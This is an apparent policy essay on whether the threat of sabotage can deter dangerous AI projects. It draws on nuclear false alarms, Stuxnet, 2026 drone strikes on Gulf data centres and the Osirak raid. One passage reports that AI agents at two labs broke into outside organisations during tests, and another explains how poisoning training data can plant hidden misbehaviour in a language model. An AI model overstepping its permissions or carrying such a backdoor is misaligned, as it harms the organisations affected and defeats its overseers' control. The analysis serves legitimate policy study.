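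Critics can reasonably claim that MAIM may have no equilibrium in which everybody reliably holds back, but the literal claim that it has no equilibrium is too strong. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium, though the players may have to choose partly at random. The worked example in which the rival chose how often to cheat had an equilibrium that included occasional secret recursions and regular attacks on innocent projects. It was stable in the sense that neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone.

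## False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems

The worked examples used invented false-alarm rates because nobody has a record of warnings about secret AI projects. There is a record for nuclear early warning: American and Soviet systems have repeatedly reported missile attacks that were not happening, and no leader has fired back. Enough is known about how several of these alarms ended to ask whether a false alarm about a data centre would end the same way.

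### From a sensor to a president

The American system of 1980 is unusually well documented because Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket motor shortly after launch and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two types of sensor rely on different physics, so the same thing is unlikely to cause a false reading in both. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, combine the data and send the results to other command posts. These include the Pentagon and, in 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

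People then judge the data in stages. Duty officers at the command posts start with a missile display conference, essentially a conference call about what is on their screens. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, senior officers join a threat assessment conference, and some forces take steps to survive an attack. The president joins at the next stage, a missile attack conference.

Leaders have to assess a warning and decide how to respond before the missiles land. A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Podvig (2002) explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that such short times make the procedures almost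 automatic, so there may be no time to recognise an error, let alone correct it.

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that other command posts saw the same picture, so the warning did not look like a local glitch.

The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, instead reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

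Missile crews prepared to launch, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board. Newspapers reported that the alarm lasted about six minutes. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the alarm ended when American leaders looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

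A 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's minute-by-minute account to President Carter of false missile warnings. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. On 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. About ten minutes later, the Pentagon's screens also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

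The officers suspected an error from the start. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But calling the conference set off a routine precaution, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

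Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and the false attack warning reappeared. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error failed, and bomber crews started their engines again. That alert lasted 17 minutes.

One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. In a memoir, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and filled the screens with twos, which fits the time of the first call and the figure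 of 2,200.

### Petrov's judgement and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that received the data. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and, as Forden and colleagues note, the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

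Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. Soviet designers had tried to prevent this by positioning the satellites to look across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would show up against black space. That night the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields apparently lined up so that the reflected light reached the satellite anyway. The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, perhaps partly because sunlight was unlikely to cause a false alarm in both sets at once.

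The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command. Petrov told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Radars could not yet check the report because missiles from America would still have been below their horizon. He later recalled waiting 23 minutes before he could be sure he was right.

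The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker, and any of them might have recognised the error. Soviet plans relied mainly on absorbing an attack and retaliating with what survived, and Podvig finds that early warning had a rather limited role in them. If no one had refuted the alarm, it would probably have led to a preliminary order that made retaliation possible, with any launch waiting for actual nuclear explosions. But no one can know how Petrov's superiors would have reacted, and he could not have known at the time.

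A real rocket set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. It was a Black Brant XII that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the Northern Lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Forden and colleagues reconstruct what the crews would have seen. The rocket's upper stage climbed at about the speed and height of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. A burnt-out stage trailed behind it at about the distance expected for a Trident, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the expected moment.

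The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion at high altitude there could have blinded Russian radars just before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields had detected no launches, although this did not rule out an attack from submarines.

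Some Western analysts took the episode as a sign that Russian command and control was failing, but Russian experts replied that the system had worked. Forden and colleagues worried more about the next alarm, because by 2000 most of the satellites that had reassured Moscow no longer worked. Podvig, one of those colleagues, wrote alone two years later that he thought the loss of satellites was very unlikely to make an error more probable, because Russian commanders had never had complete coverage and could adjust how far they relied on it.

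### How often alarms occurred, and the risk of war

Hart and Goldwater counted the American conferences over eighteen months:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible attack about twice a week, and nearly always dismissed it at the first stage. The four threat assessment conferences had different causes: the simulated attack, the chip, a radar that misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile, and a training exercise in which Soviet submarines fired four missiles. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts the repeat alarm of 6 June as a fifth conference, but *Another False Tactical Warning of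 a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, places the response below the level of a threat assessment conference.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely a false alarm is to start a war. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster. In the model, false alarms occur at random, at rates that the United States recorded between 1977 and 1983. Some get past every stage of review, and a leader then decides whether to launch. The model gives an average chance of 2% a year that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval of 0.02% to 7%.

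The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, mainly because some of the inputs are little better than guesses. One is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. Barrett and colleagues know of only one leader who explicitly considered launching, Yeltsin in 1995. Their method starts by treating every value of this probability as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases in which nobody launched. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), so a single case gives one in three, which is not a finding about Yeltsin or his successors.

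The model is more useful for comparing conditions. It assumes a crisis between the two countries about once every fifty years, lasting two to four weeks. Crises therefore take up well under 1% of the time but account for about half of the risk.

Officers accept weaker evidence of an attack during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two of them could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis, the intelligence would already suggest war, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

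### Safeguards or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their view, "the total system worked properly" because people recognised the machines' errors. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, which protected the aircraft without committing anyone to an attack. Brown likewise told Carter that the "human safeguards" had worked well, though he warned that another fault might someday cause another alarm.

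Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He regards the alarms as normal accidents, meaning failures that complex systems will keep producing however carefully people design them. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator when the real problem was the design of the command system, and that they were slow to learn because they had persuaded themselves the system was nearly foolproof. He also argued that a false alarm might have ended differently if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

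The chip could plausibly have failed during real launches. In March 1980, less than three months before it did fail, training launches by Soviet submarines led to a threat assessment conference. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that one missile's projected track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the officers could not have dismissed the false numbers so quickly, because the satellites would have detected real launches.

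Sagan also found a false alarm from the last day of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. A radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded near Tampa. In 1979, NORAD was still running simulated attacks on its live warning computers. Officers had asked for a separate test system before that year's alarm but had not received the money. The Air Force spent $16 million on one afterwards.

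The 1980 messages are also hard to defend. NORAD tested a telephone line by sending an attack warning with the missile counts left at zero, and it had no display that showed what it was sending to the other command posts. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This does not quite contradict Hart and Goldwater, since bombers can take off too early without starting a war.

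Judging by these alarms, the safeguards worked, and the officers who doubted their screens deserve credit. But the American safeguards worked when nobody in Washington expected an attack and the sensors were giving clear readings. Sagan's argument is about what would happen without those advantages, so successes in calm periods cannot refute it.

### AI in nuclear warning

Governments have published little about how far they use AI in these systems. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The head of American nuclear forces told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions but would keep people in charge. Late that year the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although several nuclear-armed states opposed it.

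Even when a person makes the launch decision, software first sorts the data and determines what that person sees. AI might recognize reflected sunlight better than the Soviet computer did in 1983. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the AI on simulations, which might make it especially likely to mistake a simulated attack, like the one in 1979, for a real one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether AI had helped. Barrett and colleagues suggest that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

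### What would end a false alarm about an AI project

In three of the four cases, the most useful safeguard was a sensor that could show that no attack was happening. Rockets give off heat, so when working satellites detected none, the officers had strong evidence against a large missile attack. Observing a data centre from outside could not rule out an intelligence recursion in the same way, because satellite images, electricity use and chip purchases all leave the purpose of the work unclear. The nearest equivalent would be an inspector or a well-placed source inside, and a rival might keep both out.

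A nuclear false alarm also resolves itself quickly, because if no missiles arrive within about half an hour, there was no attack. There is no comparable point at which a suspected recursion can be ruled out. If the rival releases an ordinary commercial model six months later, that may explain what the data centre was for, but the company could have been running a recursion as well. An innocent project could remain under suspicion for years, while analysts record each new chip purchase as possible evidence.

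Officers' expectations also helped them recognise false alarms. A surprise nuclear attack would have been close to suicidal, and an attack with five missiles, or with one flying away from Russia, made little sense. An officer could reasonably trust that judgement over a screen. A false report that a rival is automating AI research would be harder to dismiss, because doing so is not obviously suicidal and some companies openly say they are working towards it. A government that already expects a rival to do this might even repeat NORAD's crisis rule and treat its own belief about the rival's intentions as a second source. It could also interpret a loss of information, such as researchers who stop publishing, as a sign of guilt.

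The main advantage in the AI case is that governments have more time to decide. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year because leaders would have longer to decide. A government that suspects a recursion would usually have weeks. It could ask another agency to start again from the raw evidence, contact the rival or request a visit. It also has less reason to take hurried precautions. SAC had to start its bombers' engines within minutes because missiles could have destroyed the bombers on the ground, but a government that waits a week will probably still be able to sabotage a data centre.

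More time helps only if new evidence can arrive and leaders are willing to believe it. American leaders were not willing to do so before the invasion of Iraq. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, warning systems produced false reports and people corrected them. A false alarm about an AI project would more likely start with people misreading accurate data, as analysts did with Iraq's aluminium tubes, and the same people might then be responsible for checking their own conclusions.

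A leader who thought a breakthrough was close might also be unwilling to use the extra weeks, because a month's delay could seem as dangerous as a few minutes did to SAC. Soviet planners could wait for actual explosions because they expected enough of their missiles to survive them. A government facing a doubtful warning about AI would need similar confidence to wait, and the resilience proposed by Frelinger and Mueller is meant to provide it.

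## Whether sabotage could stop an AI project

Under the threshold rule, the less likely an attack is to work, the better the evidence a government needs before launching it. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success, unlike "wicked" problems such as watching rival projects and deciding when to escalate. Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a frontier AI project, so the closest evidence on covert sabotage comes from Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

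### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted making it. Its apparent target was the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran used at Natanz, which can break if it spins at the wrong speed. Stuxnet took over the motor controllers, pushed the centrifuges outside their normal speed range for short periods, and then let them run normally for weeks. It also disabled the warnings that would have alerted the operators. IR-1s often broke anyway, so the operators could blame ordinary faults.

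Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from IAEA inspectors' reports. The number of centrifuges at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Around that winter, Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11% to 12%. In the worst-damaged section, inspectors found that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges. The IR-1 centrifuges used at Natanz could fail at a rate of 10% a year without sabotage, so Iran seems to have lost more in a few months than it would have expected to lose in a bad year.

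It is less certain that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet searched for, and the inspectors did not know either. The centrifuges might instead have failed together because they came from a badly made batch, although that would not explain why they had run for so long first. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the same winter, but it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

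The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) attributed the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant to Stuxnet and added that Iran had switched off many more. But by October 2011 the plant was producing about as much enriched uranium per kilogram of feed as it had just before the infection. Another institute report, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. It also suggested that losing 1,000 centrifuges might be serious for a country with limited means to build more.

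Ivanka Barzashka, however, argued in the RUSI Journal in 2013 that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet was inconclusive and that the attack may even have helped Iran on balance. In the same year, Jon Lindsay argued in Security Studies that Stuxnet showed how difficult such attacks are to build, and that they give strong states a modest extra advantage over weak ones. If he is right, the United States and China should expect to gain less from attacking each other than the attackers gained at Natanz.

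Nobody outside the operation had a clear test of success, even though inspectors counted the centrifuges every few months. A state that sabotaged a rival's training run would have no inspectors' reports and might not know whether to try again.

Stuxnet also required very good intelligence. Natanz's control systems were not connected to the internet, and if the plant was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that the IAEA did not. A government that knew a suspicious data centre in such detail would probably also know what work went on there. A missile strike requires little more than the site's location, so the badly informed government in the invented case could bomb the data centre more easily than it could sabotage it covertly, although covert sabotage would do far less harm if the warning were false.

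Stuxnet spread far beyond its apparent target, partly because it had to pass between many computers to have a chance of reaching isolated ones. American and Chinese developers use many of the same chips and software tools, so an attack that spread this way could also damage the attacker's own AI companies.

### What a developer could restore

Developers save the state of a training run at intervals, so they can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. If saboteurs begin to corrupt a run on its 60th day and the staff notice on the 63rd, the developer loses three days of training, plus the time it takes to find the cause. If the staff don't notice until the 90th day, the developer loses a month of training. The saboteur therefore wants the damage to stay hidden, as it did at Natanz.

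Saboteurs would find it hard to do serious damage to an AI project without being noticed, because developers watch their training runs closely. Damage too slight to notice might make the model only slightly worse.

Corrupting the training data in advance, which researchers call data poisoning, could get around this, because every saved copy of the model would carry the same flaw. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so poisoning even a large training set takes little effort. But a poisoned model would not necessarily fail at research. It might work well most of the time and misbehave in certain situations, and then the sabotage would have made the project less trustworthy without stopping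 it. For a government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI, this could be worse than doing nothing.

The finished weights are even easier to protect, because a developer can keep copies in several countries. The researchers would also remember which methods worked and would not have to repeat failed experiments.

Destroying the chips would do more lasting harm, but a cyberattack might not reach enough of them. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, even though they were all of one type and in one plant. A large AI project may use different kinds of chips at sites run by different companies. Once one operator noticed an attack, the others could protect their equipment by simple means such as turning off the power.

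An intelligence recursion might be especially easy to spread across many sites. The chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, which favours keeping them close together. Thousands of artificial researchers could be spread across a dozen cities, because each copy would use a small share of the chips and could do much of its work separately. They would still need a big cluster at times to train the next generation of models. Sabotaging that cluster would delay the next generation, but the current one would keep working.

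### How long a delay

The length of the delay depends on how much computing power the developer loses and how fast its methods improve. As Scher and colleagues observed, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling to about a third of its previous amount each year. A developer that lost two thirds of its chips, and replaced none of them, could therefore reach the level it had been about to reach roughly a year late. If f is the share of computing power lost, the delay in years is

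log(1 / (1 − f)) / log 3

| Share of computing power lost | Delay if the developer replaces nothing |
|---|---|
| 11%, Stuxnet's share at Natanz | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 42% | 6 months |
| 67% | 1 year |
| 90% | Just over 2 years |

These figures are rough. The delay could be longer, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that improve its methods. It could be much shorter if the developer bought new chips or took over some that had been serving commercial customers. A government could order such a transfer in an emergency.

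The table still gives a rough idea of the scale of attack MAIM would need. Delaney's estimates for IAPS concerned attacks that would delay American projects by at least six months. To cause such a delay, by this arithmetic, China would have to disable about two fifths of the computing power available to those projects and keep it disabled, which is far more than a covert attack with Stuxnet's reach would achieve.

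Six months could still matter a great deal in a close race. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, a six-month delay would let them nearly catch up, and a government that mainly feared American dominance might think this worth the risk. A government that feared superintelligence, whoever built it, would gain only six months to negotiate or make progress on controlling AI, and it would have given its rival a reason to refuse to negotiate.

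### Large sites and scarce chips

The case for sabotage looks better when the attacker targets large data centres, because they cannot move and their addresses are known. Help Net Security describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories that includes estimates for eleven frontier data centres in the United States and China. One in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The researchers call their forecasts notional, but the size of the sites is not in serious doubt.

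A developer that lost a data centre would struggle to move the work elsewhere. The densest racks of AI chips need liquid cooling, so older data centres cannot run them without rebuilding. Spare capacity is also scarce. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with Amazon's cloud division, as saying that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. Backup copies of a model's weights would survive, but the developer would need other chips to run them.

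The chip supply is another weak point, since few countries can make advanced chips. Cutting it off would make any other damage last longer, because the victim could not replace lost chips, but it would not stop a recursion already running on installed ones. China would probably be hurt more than the United States, because it has about a sixteenth as much AI computing power. But an attack on the factories in Taiwan that are central to AI chip production would cut off American companies too.

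Building underground would protect the chips better but cost more. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a company that sells bunkers. Hall estimates that a new nuclear-hardened site would cost more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. A shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers.

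Cost is a smaller obstacle than construction time. Twenty of Hall's shelters would cost $4 billion, while each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, mostly because of the chips, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Hall thinks an underground site would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and would be harder to cool, maintain and expand. A developer that expected to automate its research within two years could not wait for an underground site.

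Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies of the data in different regions. This is good advice for a bank, but an AI developer that followed it would protect only its model weights and not its chips, which are harder to protect.

### Drones over the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

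Cloud companies prepare for the loss of a site. AWS divides each region into zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual plans failed. Banking apps and corporate services went down, and AWS told customers to restore their systems elsewhere from their own remote backups.

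AWS's repairs took far longer than it first expected. In early March, The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that AWS expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections fully. By the end of April, the estimate was several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In September, Hindustan Times reported that more than 130 services were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each.

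AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data and equipment held only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still trying to restore the other two zones. The March attack may not have caused all of these losses, because Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site some months later.

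A few cheap drones put large data centres out of use for more than six months, which is the delay an attacker would want. AWS owned the centres and had engineers at the sites, yet its first estimate of the damage was badly wrong. An enemy relying on satellite pictures would do no better. It might bomb a site again when it was already beyond repair, or wrongly conclude that the project had stopped.

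The effect on customers was much smaller, since AWS says most of them had resumed work in other regions. The main difference between a regional cloud site and a frontier training site is how easily work can move elsewhere. A bank in Dubai needs only a small part of a data centre, and AWS has room for it in Europe, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips may find no other site in the world with enough free capacity. However, a training run can stop for a month and lose only that time, whereas a bank's customers notice an outage within minutes. The data that AWS could not recover belonged to customers who had not copied it elsewhere, and a frontier developer would very likely keep copies of its most valuable model at other sites.

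The setting was also unusually favourable to the attacker. The sites were within 200 miles of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war and had little reason to hold back once it was under attack. New Carlisle is in the American Midwest, which China could not reach with cheap drones from its own territory, and an attack there would start a war. The repairs in the Gulf were also made in a war zone, which may have slowed them.

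AI sites are usually much larger than the cloud sites, so they would be easier to hit if a missile could reach them. In April, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data centre that American companies are helping to build near Abu Dhabi, and published a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location, which had not been public, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Iran did not carry out the threat.

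The attacks on Amazon may nevertheless have changed the project. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. People familiar with the plans said in the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, with some underground buildings, air defences, and backup power and cooling. Nobody could say what this would add to the cost or construction time. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

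Fear of attack can also delay a project by driving away its customers. OpenAI had not signed its expected lease at the campus by September, according to people familiar with the matter. Doug Madory, who studies the internet at the security company Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz and said that "if you hit two, you scare the others off". But Amazon and Microsoft were still going ahead with their plans in Saudi Arabia, and a government that thought its survival depended on superintelligence would be harder to deter than a tenant.

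### Good enough for criminals, weak enough for spies

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) conclude that deterrence by sabotage, as in MAIM, largely requires AI companies to have enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but not so much that rival states can't see what a project is doing or sabotage it. They thought projects were probably visible enough and easy enough to sabotage at the time, since frontier training needed many thousands of chips, but that this might not last. They rated the risk of war as high in a world that relied on this kind of deterrence.

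Security can be strong enough to keep out criminals but still let in states, because states have better hackers, as well as spies, informers and years to prepare. AI could reduce that advantage. If criminals could rent an AI system that hacked as well as a government agency, a developer could not keep them out without also keeping out Chinese and American intelligence.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, which gave developers new reasons to tighten security. The incidents have probably made covert sabotage harder without ruling it out. Both companies strengthened their controls, mainly to contain AI systems. Cutting a system off from the internet also makes it harder for outsiders to reach, but Natanz showed that they still can. Guarding against a foreign intelligence service also requires screening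 staff, checking suppliers and protecting the power supply, which better control of AI agents does not provide. Hendrycks himself estimated that security against a superpower would take many years to build.

Tighter security could weaken deterrence well before that. Within months, a company can encrypt its messages, restrict access to its research and watch its staff more closely, which would leave a foreign government knowing less about the project. During the three years or more that it might take to move the data centre underground, the government in the invented case would have worse evidence about it and fewer covert ways to disable it, but could still hit it with missiles as easily as before.

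## Whether strikes delay or accelerate weapons programmes

The value of a missile strike on a data centre depends mostly on what the victim does over the next few years, which is harder to predict than the physical damage. A government might abandon the project, rebuild it, or start a larger one in secret. Attacks on nuclear sites offer some evidence. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq is the most cited example, both for and against such strikes.

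### The reactor at Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, still said publicly that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

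A reactor makes plutonium when uranium inside it absorbs neutrons, so Iraq could have put extra uranium in or around the core and extracted the plutonium later. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium this would have yielded. The last column below divides 5 kilograms by each estimate. That amount is enough for a bomb only with an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

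| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Researchers at the US Congress thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one bomb. Part of the disagreement was over how much Iraq could cheat without being caught. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the reactor core could raise output to 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, but that inspectors or the French would very probably notice it.

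French technicians were to work at the reactor until 1989, and IAEA inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Critics of the inspections argued that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for some months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

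Iraq could also have seized the reactor's first load of fuel, about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and made a bomb from it. The fuel survived the raid, so this danger remained. Iraq tried to make such a bomb shortly before the 1991 Gulf War and failed.

Iraq may have wanted the Osirak reactor mainly for training. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, finds that it was meant to teach Iraqi scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a better, uninspected reactor. If so, Israel was right about Saddam's nuclear ambitions but wrong about how he would pursue them.

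### The raid and Iraq's response

Israel tried other methods before bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor. When diplomacy failed, explosions damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse in April 1979, and three scientists working on the project were murdered, presumably by Israeli agents. In October 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin asked his security cabinet to approve an air strike. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, describes an intense argument in which the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb. Begin, who feared another Holocaust, overruled them.

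On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. It had not yet started operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Saddam had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. Three months after the raid on Osirak, he put Jafar back to work and told him to secretly build something that would deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings, disguise them and mask their heat.

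*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, to examine how Israel's 1981 raid changed Iraq's nuclear programme. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's effort before the raid had been "directionless and disorganized" (quoted in Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). The raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq to use uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult technical route.

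The growth in staff and money does not prove this on its own, because Iraq fought a long war with Iran during the same decade and had other reasons to want a bomb. Jafar's return is better evidence, since it came so soon after the raid and Saddam gave Israel as his reason. American intelligence was divided at the time. A State Department assessment of August 1981, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), called the setback temporary and suggested that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (June 1983) called the setback significant and judged that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

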